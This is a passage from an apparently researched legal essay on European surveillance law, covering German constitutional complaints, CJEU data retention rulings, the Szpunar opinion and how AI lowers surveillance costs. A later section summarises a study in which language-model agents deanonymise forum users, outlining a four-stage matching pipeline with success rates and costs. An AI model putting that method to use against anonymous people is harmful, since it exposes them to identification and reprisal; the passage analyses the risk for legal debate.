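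The complainants had raised many of these points, but Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) found that they said too little about what the constitution required and did not explain why other provisions of state police and data protection law did not already supply the missing safeguards. This leading judgment on police data analysis therefore does not settle which procedural safeguards AI needs.

The 2024 complaint seems designed to avoid a repeat. It runs to nearly 100 pages, with separate sections on AI, discrimination and the lack of safeguards elsewhere in the law.

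The CJEU took more initiative in the passenger data case. According to Forget, neither the Ligue nor the Belgian court had raised the use of algorithms, but the CJEU asked the EU institutions about it before the hearing. It then ruled out machine learning for part of the screening. A court that raises issues itself depends less on the skill of whoever brings the case, although the parties may have less opportunity to prepare their arguments.

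Other German complaints have failed completely. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2021), the court rejected a challenge to the police's use of undisclosed security flaws to hack devices, partly because the complainants should have tried other courts first. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2022), it dismissed a complaint about Hesse's police hacking powers as insufficiently argued. Eight months later, the complainants in the Hesse data analysis case withdrew their own objections to the same hacking powers, according to a letter to the court by Singelnstein (2022).

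A legislature can also change the law while a case is pending. In October 2022, GFF (2022) filed a complaint against the power of the police in North Rhine-Westphalia to merge and analyse data. The state amended its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the complaint. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* notes that the police may still use Palantir's software under the new rules. After more than three years, the complainants had no ruling on the old law and would need a new case to challenge the amended one.

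### Who brings the cases

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation founded in 2015, brings cases to establish general legal principles and was behind the Hesse and Hamburg complaints. In an interview for Kurz and Eickstädt's *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz explains how it looks for people who are likely enough to come under surveillance. According to the article, GFF currently has 26 surveillance cases. In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net has repeatedly challenged retention and intelligence rules before the country's highest administrative court, and one challenge led to a major CJEU ruling in 2020.

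Companies sometimes sue too, because retention laws impose duties on them. The German internet provider SpaceNet did, and its case also went to the CJEU. Police analysis of existing records imposes no comparable duty on phone companies, so they have much less reason to challenge it.

Filing a constitutional complaint in Germany is free, but preparing a good one against a surveillance law takes a lot of work. It needs suitable complainants, knowledge of the software and a detailed account of the surrounding law. Complainants may also have to disclose their dealings with the police. Those in the first Hesse case included Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence service had observed since her youth, according to GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. The court received 4,722 complaints in 2025 and accepted only a small share for decision. Even complainants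 who win may not recover all their costs. Hesse and Hamburg had to repay only two-thirds of the complainants' necessary expenses because the complaints succeeded only in part.

The Ligue des droits humains relies on lawyers who work for little or no pay. According to Forget, they prepare cases in their spare time, often alone, while the state can hire large firms.

GFF depends on donations. In its end-of-year appeal, *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!* (2026), the group says it could not bring several promising cases in 2026 because it lacked time and money. It is asking for 50,000 euros, which it must raise before it can start a complaint against planned federal police powers. These powers would let the police use AI to match faces against photos from the internet and use software to link police databases.

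Relying on a few groups has some advantages. They build up expertise, choose strong cases and can learn from a failed argument, as the second Hesse complaint suggests. But whether a law gets reviewed may depend on whether one of them has a lawyer available during the year after it takes effect. Court records therefore don't show whether a law went unchallenged because it was sound or because no group could take it on in time.

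### Two timelines

The delay is easiest to measure in two cases, the case against Hesse's 2018 law and one against British bulk interception. The British case began after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents revealing the scale of the interception.

| | Hesse police analysis | UK bulk interception |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Law in force, July 2018 | Snowden disclosures, June 2013 |
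| Case filed | 2019 | September 2013 |
| First judgment | None before the final one | September 2018 |
| Final hearing | December 2022 | July 2019 |
| Final judgment | February 2023 | May 2021 |
| Starting point to final judgment | 4 years 7 months | Almost 8 years |

By the time of the hearing, police in Hesse were using the contested clause about 12,000 times a year. If they had used it at that rate from the start, they would have run about 55,000 analyses before the judgment. The real number is probably lower, since the police may have needed time to adopt the platform, but it is still large.

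The technology changed a great deal over the same period. In June 2018, OpenAI released its first GPT language model, which needed extra training for each new kind of task. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, 20 days before the hearing in Karlsruhe. By the time of the judgment, anyone could paste a document into ChatGPT and ask for a summary. Hesse's officials assured the judges that they were not using AI, but these advances show how much more a broadly worded law could come to allow while a case was waiting.

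The British case took longer because it passed through more stages. The campaign group Big Brother Watch and others applied directly to the ECtHR in 2013. Ten human rights organisations, including Privacy International, first went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal and applied to the ECtHR in 2015. The ECtHR joined these cases with one brought by journalists. A panel of seven judges ruled in 2018, and the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, then heard the case again. It found a violation in 2021, after Parliament had already replaced the law at issue, which dated from 2000.

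The agencies' software is secret, so only public systems can be compared. In 2013, translation programs still produced clumsy text, and automatic transcripts of ordinary conversation contained many errors. By 2021, neural networks had greatly improved both, and GPT-3, released in 2020, could summarise a passage without being trained specifically for that task. Foreign-language calls that once needed a linguist had become much easier to search.

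Neither case was unusually slow. Zakharov waited nine years for his judgment. The German court took about five years to decide a complaint about data mining in a counter-terrorism database (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2020) and about eight to decide complaints about the interception of international communications (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024). Two more complaints about police analysis, against Hesse's revised law and a Bavarian one, were still pending when Bäuerle wrote in September 2026.

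### Shortening the wait

A court can restrict a law while the case is pending. Germany's constitutional court weighs the harm of leaving a law in force that it later finds unconstitutional against the harm of suspending one it later upholds. It requires especially strong reasons to suspend a statute. In March 2008, a little over two months after data retention began, it limited the authorities' access to the stored records but let the storage continue. In 2016 it refused to suspend the next data retention law. Both times it considered storage alone less harmful than later use. By that reasoning, the court should be more willing to restrict automated analysis than storage while a case is pending, because analysis is itself a use of the data.

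In France, the Constitutional Council can review a law before it takes effect. The president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can send it a newly passed law, and it normally has a month to decide. Parliament passed an intelligence act on 24 June 2015, and the council ruled on 23 July. It struck out the article on international surveillance but accepted algorithms that scan connection data for signs of terrorism.

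This is far quicker than the German procedure, but politicians decide whether to use it, and the judges have no record of how the power works in practice. The figure of 12,000 analyses a year in Hesse emerged only because the police had been using the software. A provision that the council has approved is also largely protected from later constitutional challenge unless circumstances change. A big advance in analysis software might count as such a change, but a challenger would have to persuade the courts. The council does not check laws against EU law, and in 2020 the CJEU set strict conditions for the kind of scanning the council had accepted.

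Germany's Federal Constitutional Court judges a law by what it permits, so challengers don't have to wait for the police to acquire better software, although proceedings are no faster. Hamburg's authorities argued that their rule only gave officers a technical aid, no different in kind from looking in a file, and that the legislature had rejected predictive policing. The court replied that such intentions had to appear in the wording. It declared the rule void even though Hamburg's police had never used it.

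Governments may reasonably object that this approach lets courts condemn them for things they have no plans to do, but they can avoid this by writing narrower laws. If they later want software that does more, they have to amend the law, which gives challengers another year to file a complaint.

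## Limits on collecting data

Most of the major surveillance cases to reach the CJEU concern data retention. In six rulings between 2014 and 2024, the court decided which records a state may make companies keep, and for what purposes. The first two rulings set a strict rule. Since then, the debate has been about exceptions to it, and Szpunar's proposal would create one that could cover almost all traffic and location data.

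### The rule against storing everyone's records

The Data Retention Directive of 2006 made phone and internet companies store their customers' traffic and location data. Its preamble mentioned the London bombings of July 2005 and asserted that retention had proved "necessary and effective" in several member states. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the directive in Dublin. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia and 11,130 individuals also brought cases, according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2014).

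In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court declared the whole directive invalid, mainly because it covered practically everyone without any link to crime. The judges also objected that it made no exception for people with a duty of professional secrecy, such as lawyers, that no court or independent body had to approve access, and that companies could store the records outside the EU. Because the court found so many defects, it was unclear whether storing everyone's data was unlawful in itself or only when the safeguards were this weak.

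Governments preferred the second reading, but the phone company Tele2 Sverige preferred the first. The day after the ruling, it told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing data under Sweden's retention law, and the regulator ordered it to resume. In Britain, Parliament passed an emergency law in July 2014 that let ministers order companies to store data for up to 12 months. The Labour MP Tom Watson and others challenged the law.

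The CJEU decided the Swedish and British cases together in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016). Since the Data Retention Directive no longer existed, the judges relied on an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. It requires companies to erase or anonymise traffic data once the data are no longer needed for carrying a communication or billing. Article 15 lets member states make exceptions where necessary and proportionate, for example to protect national security or prosecute crime. The court reasoned that a duty to store everyone's data would turn the exception into the rule. States therefore could not impose such a duty to fight crime, however serious the crime and however strict the rules on access.

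They could still require targeted retention to fight serious crime. As Mildebrath and González Vidal explain, the court also set conditions for access to the data. A court or independent body must normally approve each request in advance, and the authorities must notify the people concerned once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

A smaller Spanish case, *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), influenced later cases. Police investigating a robbery wanted to know who had activated SIM cards in a stolen phone. The court held that only a serious interference with privacy needs a serious crime to justify it. It allowed the request even for an ordinary robbery, because a name linked to a SIM card reveals little about someone's life.

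### Ranking the aims

In *La Quadrature du Net I* (2020), the court applied this idea to French and Belgian laws that made companies store everyone's data for a year. It confirmed that states could not require this as a standing precaution against crime, but it allowed governments to order general retention when they face a genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must expire, although the government may renew it if the threat continues, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

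In the ruling, the judges ranked national security as the most important aim because it protects the essential functions of the state and society, followed by fighting serious crime and then crime in general. They also ranked data by what it reveals, with names and addresses at the bottom and traffic and location data at the top.

A source IP address, the one from which someone connects, does not show whom they contacted, but anyone who can match it with website logs can reconstruct what that person read online. The court therefore called storing these addresses a serious interference. It also accepted that an IP address may be the only lead to someone who commits an offence online. As a compromise, it allowed states to store everyone's source IP addresses for a limited time to fight serious crime.

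Two rulings in 2022 rejected ways around this ranking. The first, CJEU (2022), known as *Garda Síochána*, concerned a 2011 Irish law that required companies to keep telephone data for two years. A man convicted of murder challenged the law because the prosecution had used his phone records. The European Commission suggested that particularly serious crime could count as a threat to national security. The court disagreed because even a high general risk of serious crime differs from a specific threat to the state. Denmark suggested that police fighting serious crime could at least use the records that companies already held for national security. The court rejected that too, since a restriction on storage would mean little if police could use any data already stored.

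In the second case, *SpaceNet*, the CJEU examined a German law about as restrained as a general retention law can be. Companies had to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten weeks. The law excluded emails and the websites people visited, and it exempted certain counselling helplines. Germany also pointed to its strict rules on access and data security. The court found that even a few weeks of such data could reveal people's daily habits, movements and relationships, so the short storage period could not make up for the law's coverage of nearly everyone.

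### What states may have companies keep

The table combines these rulings with the 2024 ruling on IP addresses. It covers only storage, and wherever it lists storage as permitted, the rulings also require safeguards against abuse.

| Type of data | National security | Serious crime | Any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' names and addresses | Everyone's, with no fixed time limit | Everyone's, with no fixed time limit | Everyone's, with no fixed time limit |
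| Source IP addresses, in watertight separation from other data | Everyone's, for no longer than strictly necessary | Everyone's, for no longer than strictly necessary | Everyone's, for no longer than strictly necessary, with regular checks on the separation |
| Source IP addresses, without that separation | Everyone's, for a limited time | Everyone's, for a limited time | Not allowed |
| Traffic and location data that can reveal private life | Everyone's, under a temporary and reviewable order, if the threat is genuine and present or foreseeable | Targeted retention or quick freeze, for a limited time | Not allowed |

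Access to stored data follows the same ranking of aims. An authority may use the data only for the aim that justified keeping them, or for a more important one. One awkward result is that detectives investigating a murder cannot obtain records of a suspect's movements that a phone company holds because of a terrorist threat.

These limits also depend on what counts as a serious crime. National law normally defines the term, but states may not stretch it to cover plainly minor offences. In a 2024 case from Bolzano, Italy, prosecutors wanted call records to investigate two phone thefts, which qualified because aggravated theft carried a long enough maximum sentence. The CJEU accepted the Italian threshold but held that a judge must be able to refuse access if the particular offence is manifestly not serious.

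### Why police object to the alternatives

Targeted retention requires the authorities to choose in advance whose data companies will keep. They can select people linked to serious crime by objective evidence. They can also select places, such as areas with a high rate of serious crime or busy sites like airports and stations, even if they suspect no one in particular there.

Police forces object that they cannot predict where a kidnapping will happen or who will commit a first offence. The companies also have a practical problem because the area a phone mast serves does not follow administrative borders and customers move in and out of it all day. Estonia told other member states in 2023 that the criteria were impractical. In a 2025 survey that Mildebrath and González Vidal describe, governments feared weaker investigations, technical difficulties and constitutional problems. They did not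 specify the constitutional problems in the survey, but an obvious one is equal treatment, since companies might store the movements of people in a poor district but not in a richer one.

Some experts in a group the European Commission set up in 2023 proposed storing data generally and targeting only access to it, although the CJEU had already rejected that approach. The practical objections to targeting storage are still fair, because criteria broad enough to satisfy the police tend to cover most of the country. Critics say this has happened in Belgium and Denmark.

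Quick freeze requires no predictions, because police wait until they know of a serious crime before having records preserved. They still need permission to see those records. According to *Garda Síochána*, an order can extend beyond suspects to a victim, the victim's contacts, or phones near the scene. The time limit is 30 days in Slovenia, extendable once to 60; 90 days in Spain, extendable by up to 90 more; and 12 months in Austria.

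How much data a freeze can preserve depends on what companies have already kept for their own purposes, mainly billing and network security. A customer on a flat-rate tariff may generate few billing records. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's police and prosecution agencies, said in a 2025 report that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive.

Police mostly request recent data, which suggests that speed would help. In a 2011 evaluation by the Commission, around 70% of the data were no more than three months old when police first asked for them, and around 90% were no more than six months old. But some crimes, especially fraud and child sexual abuse, come to light much later. The figures also don't measure how important each request was, so the oldest tenth may include some of the cases where records mattered most. They are stronger evidence against storing data for two years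 than for relying on quick freeze alone.

Quick freeze can also undermine the rule it is meant to follow. French law appears to let investigators freeze data that companies hold for national security and then use it to fight crime, although the CJEU forbids such use. The measure works only because the state has already had everyone's data stored, even though each police order looks targeted.

### The 2024 ruling on IP addresses

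The case that changed the rules on IP addresses was about illegal file-sharing. Rights holders in France collect the IP addresses of people who share films and music on peer-to-peer networks. A public authority, called Hadopi at the time of the case, asks internet providers which customer was using each address and sends that customer a warning. After repeated offences, it can refer the matter to prosecutors. According to EDRi, the authority makes several million automated requests a year.

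This scheme looked unlawful under the 2020 ruling. Providers could identify the customers because French law made them store everyone's IP addresses. The CJEU had allowed such storage only for fighting serious crime or for more important aims, and sharing a film is not usually a serious crime. The CJEU considered the case important enough to hear as a full court, which it rarely does.

Storing IP addresses had counted as a serious interference because someone could combine them with other data and draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. In *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024), the court reasoned that if the law and the technical system really prevented this, a stored address would do little more than identify a customer, so the interference would not be serious and any crime could justify it. The court also saw a risk that online offenders would systematically escape punishment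 if police could not identify them.

Providers must keep each category of data, including IP addresses and customers' names, completely apart from the others on a secure and reliable system. They may link an address to a name only through a technical process that keeps the rest of the data separated. An authority other than the one requesting the data must regularly check that the system works.

The court also barred Hadopi's officials from using IP addresses to track what people do online, and from disclosing which files someone shared except when referring the case to prosecutors. If repeated requests about the same person could let Hadopi build a picture of that person's private life, a court or independent body must approve the next step, and this review may not be fully automated.

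Even with these limits, the ruling allows a good deal of storage. IP addresses identify people less reliably than they used to, because many mobile operators give one address to large numbers of customers at once. To tell these customers apart, a provider needs the exact time and the port number, which distinguishes connections that share an address. Europol and Eurojust want companies to store port numbers too. But a phone opens new connections constantly, so these logs could show much more about when and how someone uses the internet than an address alone. EDRi warns that storing them may be a serious interference.

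### The Szpunar opinion

Szpunar's opinion of 3 September 2026 in the Belgian case *Académie Fiscale* would apply the same reasoning to all traffic and location data, although the questions before the court are fairly narrow. According to the CJEU's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Cour constitutionnelle (Belgium)* (2025), they concern data that phone and internet companies keep for four or 12 months to deal with fraud, network misuse and security breaches. The companies may keep the data for longer in specific cases. They may also keep other data they consider useful, without consulting or notifying an independent authority.

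Szpunar used the case to propose what he called a necessary development of the case law. As Berthélémy and Lund describe his argument, the rules since 2020 have forced companies to keep separate sets of data for national security, serious crime and ordinary crime. These sets partly overlap, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak or misuse. In France and Denmark, national security retention has in practice become permanent, which makes the duplication worse.

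His solution would allow general retention for any purpose listed in the ePrivacy Directive, including ordinary crime, if the separation lasted for the entire storage period and prevented anyone from drawing precise conclusions about a customer's private life. Companies could store only what was strictly necessary. The bottom row of the table would change from "not allowed" to "everyone's, with separation".

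Belgium would still lose because its law covers a very broad set of data and does not require different categories to be kept separate. According to the CJEU, Szpunar also objected that the law was too vague because it let companies partly decide what to store and for how long. Other countries would have similar trouble. *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms*, an analysis by the Irish law firm Matheson, finds that Ireland's 2022 law imposes general security duties but no express duty to separate categories of data.

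The court heard the case on 14 April 2026 and had not given judgment by 5 December.

### Giving way or refining the rule

Berthélémy and Lund argue that the CJEU has been giving way to governments since 2020 by allowing one exception after another. They note that Szpunar was also the Advocate General in the file-sharing case. In that case, he urged the court to be more "pragmatic", partly because member states refused to apply its rulings, and the judges largely followed him. On this account, governments did better by resisting the case law than they would have by complying.

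Others think the court has only refined its rule. They could point out that since 2018 the aim needed to justify an interference has depended on how serious the interference is, and that the judges were already concerned in 2014 with what data reveal about private life. On this view, separation matters because it changes what the data can reveal. The court also kept to its rule in two 2022 cases, even though one involved a convicted murderer and the other a comparatively modest German law. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Polish and Slovenian retention laws breached the Convention, adopting much of the CJEU's reasoning.

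Specialists disagree on how far the 2024 ruling reaches. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes it as a partial departure from the strict approach, while others read it as limited to its unusual facts. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in November 2024 that the ruling's reasoning could not justify wider retention of traffic and location data, but Szpunar has now proposed using it for that purpose.

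The refinement argument is plausible for IP addresses. An address reveals little until someone matches it with other records, so keeping those records apart limits what a provider or an intruder can learn. But the court found this solution only after governments had spent years resisting its rulings.

The argument is much weaker for location data, which reveal a lot even when they aren't matched with other data. In *SpaceNet*, the judges treated a few weeks of stored data as enough for a detailed picture of someone's life. If they now accept general retention of location data to fight ordinary crime, they will have abandoned the core of the 2016 ruling, however they describe the change. They could instead adopt Szpunar's test and apply it strictly. A state would then have to show that nobody could draw precise conclusions from the stored data, which may be impossible for a year of one phone's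 locations.

### Whether separation still protects people

A company could store calls, locations and IP addresses on separate systems, give each customer a different random code in each one, and keep the key that matches those codes elsewhere. This would remove the shared details that let software link records, so a thief who copied one set could not simply look up the same person in another.

A computer can match records even when they share no identifying number. If one system shows that a customer made calls at 9.14, 12.40 and 18.03, and another shows that a phone used particular masts at exactly those times, a few such matches are enough to link the customer to the phone. Preventing this would mean making the times less precise, but investigators often need precise times.

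A single category of data can also reveal a great deal. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied 15 months of phone location data for 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an approximate place and hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Someone who knew roughly where a person had been at four different times could therefore usually find that person's whole record in a dataset without names.

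Call records pose a similar problem. For *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell collected call and text records from more than 800 volunteers and matched the numbers with public directories. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology centre and had phoned a hotline for a heart monitor, which pointed to an irregular heartbeat. Keeping this volunteer's call records separate from location data would not have hidden the condition, because the other information needed to infer it came from public sources.

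Separation also ends when the police receive the data, because it binds only the company. An investigator who lawfully obtains records of a suspect's calls from one system and movements from another can load both into an analysis platform. Hesse's software already contained telephone traffic data alongside police files. The 2024 ruling requires courts to consider what else the requesting authority knows when judging how serious an intrusion the access is. But according to Mildebrath and González Vidal, the legal scholar Marcin Rojszczak thinks the court gave too little weight to the authorities' ability to combine data and draw inferences.

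Separation most benefits the people police never ask about. As long as companies hold the records and officers must request them one person at a time, nobody can search the whole population for suspicious patterns. This protection depends on requests remaining few and specific. Hadopi's millions of automated requests show that a state can ask about people one by one and still reach a large part of the population.

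Separating the records companies hold from police use also depends on the law staying as it is. Once companies hold a year of everyone's calls and movements, a parliament can remove the separation by amending a statute, and police could then link records from before the amendment. If companies had never stored the records, parliament could only order them to start collecting, and police would have no earlier records to link.

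## What AI does to the cost of surveillance and to the test

Even when a statute allows a government to link everyone's calls and movements, somebody has to do the linking and interpret the results. For a long time, the cost of that work protected people whom the law left unprotected.

### Cost as a protection

Lawyers usually define a person's right by what others must not do to that person. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, pointed out that people are protected in much the same way when intruding on them is difficult or expensive enough. For instance, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private, and legislatures don't need to ban looking into bags from a distance because nobody can do it. Surden called these protections structural privacy rights. One of his main examples is the effort of gathering and analysing large amounts of information, which has long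 kept people anonymous.

When a new technology removes the effort that surveillance once required, the protection that effort provided disappears without a vote. Legislators often notice only afterwards because no statute mentioned it. Surden does not suggest restoring every lost barrier in full. High costs stop useful conduct along with harmful conduct, while a law can be more selective. For example, a search that is too expensive to run protects a kidnapper as well as a dissident.

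Orin Kerr, another American law professor, built a theory of judging on a similar idea. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) argued that the Supreme Court adjusts this protection to keep the balance of power roughly where it was, tightening the rules when technology gives the police much more power and loosening them when it helps criminals.

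Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to measure when that balance has tipped. They were responding to *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Jones* that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani estimated the costs. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits, and following someone covertly on foot took about five agents. The table shows their estimates for tracking one person around the clock for 28 days.

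| Method | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in a car, following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking through the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

They proposed a rule of thumb that if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment should apply. They admitted that ten was somewhat arbitrary, but the rule fits the cases. Beepers cut the cost of following a car by less than two-thirds, and in 1983 the Supreme Court accepted their use on public roads. GPS cut the cost almost 300-fold compared with a beeper, and in *Jones* five justices objected to tracking someone that way for weeks.

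The rule works less well when technology improves in small steps, as AI models do with new versions every few months. Two improvements that each cut the cost fivefold would make surveillance 25 times cheaper, yet neither would meet the rule's threshold unless a court compared the second one with the original method.

Bankston and Soltani's figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the data. GPS made it cheap to record someone's movements for 28 days, but an officer still had to study the data. Language models reduce the cost of that work.

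### Identifying people from what they write

An experiment on anonymous internet accounts shows the size of that reduction most clearly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers but left in details such as interests and institutions. A language model summarised each person's posts, and an AI agent with web search tried to identify the author.

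The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer in nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while the researchers say a human investigator could need hours. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit.

They also tried the agent on real research participants. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect their privacy. The agent worked on 33 of these transcripts and named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them.

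An agent that searches the web for one person at a time is a poor tool for comparing whole databases, so the team built a second system that works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model picks out revealing details from someone's posts, such as jobs, places and hobbies.
2. **Search.** The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar people get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
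3. **Reason.** A model compares these candidates in detail and chooses one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** The system estimates how sure it is of each match, so that its operator can keep only the safest ones.

The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matches. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

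Another test used only opinions about films. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several forums and tried to match what each person wrote in one forum with what they wrote elsewhere. The system matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third test, the team split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and mixed the later parts in among 10,000 candidates. The system matched about a third of the histories, and 99% of its answers were correct.

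Lermen and colleagues warn that their method may succeed less often in the real world. People who link their accounts publicly probably care less about anonymity and reveal more than people who are hiding. Two halves of one person's account also resemble each other more than two separate accounts would, and the models may have seen some of the posts in training. The researchers estimate that with a million LinkedIn candidates, the system would still find about 45% of matches with 90% of its answers right, but they extrapolated this from much smaller pools. On the other hand, newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and the others they used.

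The experiment supports Surden's account of privacy. Lermen and colleagues say that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, so the models' main advantage is that they cost less.

### Reading private material

There is less public evidence on how well models handle intercepted calls or seized phones, because agencies rarely describe this work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) collects some reports of related uses. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights protests, and reportedly to translate protest announcements. A year later, after a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, investigations reported that Maven, Palantir's military data platform, included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence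 reports. Hussain and Vincent caution that the extent of such use is still unclear.

Neither case proves that a model has read raw intercepts. Protest announcements are public, and an analyst has normally processed the material in an intelligence report. But a model needs the same skills to translate and summarise a private message as a public one. The difference is whether the agency can obtain the message, which depends on its collection powers and the law.

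### A million people, by hand and by machine

Suppose a government wants to identify the owners of a million anonymous accounts, perhaps because they wrote about a protest. It could use investigators or the web-searching agent that Lermen and colleagues tested.

Assume that an investigator costs $50 an hour, works 2,600 hours a year, as FBI agents do, and needs four hours per account. The hourly cost comes from Bankston and Soltani and is based on pay in about 2013. The four hours are a guess, since Lermen and colleagues say only "hours". Assume that the AI agent costs $1 to $4 per account, as Lermen and colleagues put it, and takes ten minutes per attempt, with 1,000 copies running at once. Assume also that it does as well as it did on the Hacker News users.

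| | Investigators | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per account | $200 | $1 to $4 |
| Total cost | $200 million | $1 million to $4 million |
| Total working time | 4 million hours | About 167,000 hours |
| Time to finish | A year, with about 1,540 investigators | A week, with 1,000 copies |

The agent is between 50 and 200 times cheaper than a human investigator. The guess about human speed hardly affects the conclusion, because even at $4 per account, the agent meets the tenfold rule as long as an investigator needs at least 48 minutes per account. Higher wages would widen the cost gap. If people hid more carefully, the agent would find fewer of them.

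On these assumptions, the agent would name about 740,000 people, roughly 74,000 of them wrongly. Having officers spend ten minutes checking each name would add about $6.2 million to the cost. The whole operation would still cost no more than about $10 million, but checking would be its largest expense. An agency under pressure to save money would therefore have a reason to cut the checking, even though it is the only step that protects innocent people.

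### What changes at each step of the test

AI does not change the aim of a surveillance law, but it makes the law's suitability easier to show. Challengers could once argue that an agency collecting everyone's records would have too many to analyze and would learn little from them. That argument is much weaker when software can read them all.

AI also makes it easier for the state to show necessity, because no affordable number of officers could get through as much material as a model. Challengers can reply that AI improves the milder measures too. With a language model, police can learn more from one suspect's records, and do so sooner, than they could before. A fair comparison would therefore assume that police use AI for both mass and targeted analysis. If judges instead compare mass analysis by AI with targeted analysis by hand, the government will nearly always win on necessity.

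AI can hurt the government's case at the balancing stage. When analysis was expensive, most people's stored records sat unread, and the harm to those people was mainly the risk that someone might look. AI makes analysis cheaper, so a person or a machine is much more likely to read the records.

AI also makes harmless-looking data revealing. Ten films were enough to find almost half of the Reddit users in the experiment, though few people would think of a list of films as sensitive. Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance*, imagine a driver on her way to a peaceful protest whose car passes a number plate camera. The camera also reads the pro-immigration slogan on her bumper sticker and sends an alert about it. Cameras already on the road can therefore be used to record drivers' political opinions.

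AI creates a problem for the CJEU's ranking of data, which puts customers' names and addresses at the bottom. If software can connect a name to years of anonymous posts about an illness or a political party, the name completes a detailed profile. The court would do better to judge data by what an agency could infer from them when combined with everything else it holds. Its 2024 ruling on IP addresses partly does this, but the ranking still starts from the type of data.

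The table uses Alexy's formula, in which a result above 1 means that the right prevails, to show how these changes combine for two measures. The first is the earlier example of storing everyone's location data for a year. The second lets police collect everything people post online under false names. Storing location data was already a serious interference (4). Collecting the posts was a light one (1) when officers could read only a few of them, but it becomes serious once software can identify who wrote them.

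On the government's side, assume that cheap analysis makes the claim that the data will help certain (1) rather than plausible (½). This assumption favours the government, because analysing more records does not necessarily solve more crimes. The expected benefit is light for theft, moderate for online fraud and serious for terrorism. The abstract weights are 4 for life and 2 each for privacy and property.

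| Measure and aim | W with costly analysis | W with cheap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Location data, theft | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 |
| Location data, terrorism | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 8 ÷ 16 = ½ |
| Anonymous posts, online fraud | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 |
| Anonymous posts, terrorism | 2 ÷ 8 = ¼ | 8 ÷ 16 = ½ |

Without AI, collecting anonymous posts to fight fraud and storing location data to fight terrorism are both matters for parliament. AI makes collecting the posts unlawful because it strengthens the case for privacy more than the case for security. For location data, it strengthens the case for security more, which makes storing them lawful.

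The second result is partly due to the scale's upper limit. Storing everyone's movements already had the highest score for seriousness, so only the government's side of the formula can rise, even though the same records now reveal more. If judges added a further grade of 8 for data that a machine will actually read, both location results would return to 8 and 1. Judges can make the same mistake without a formula. A court that called general retention "particularly serious" in 2014 has few stronger words left for retention combined with automated analysis.

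The result for anonymous posts depends on how well challengers prove the risk of identification. If a judge considers that risk merely plausible, the weight on the privacy side is halved, and the fraud case returns to a tie. Challengers therefore need experiments like the one by Lermen and colleagues as much as governments need figures on solved crimes. Researchers can test public models on public data, but they usually cannot test the software the police use.

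### The American route

American judges deal with falling costs differently. They first ask whether the police carried out a "search". If so, officers generally need a warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause and must specify what they may search. Judges do not normally ask whether a whole surveillance programme does more good than harm.

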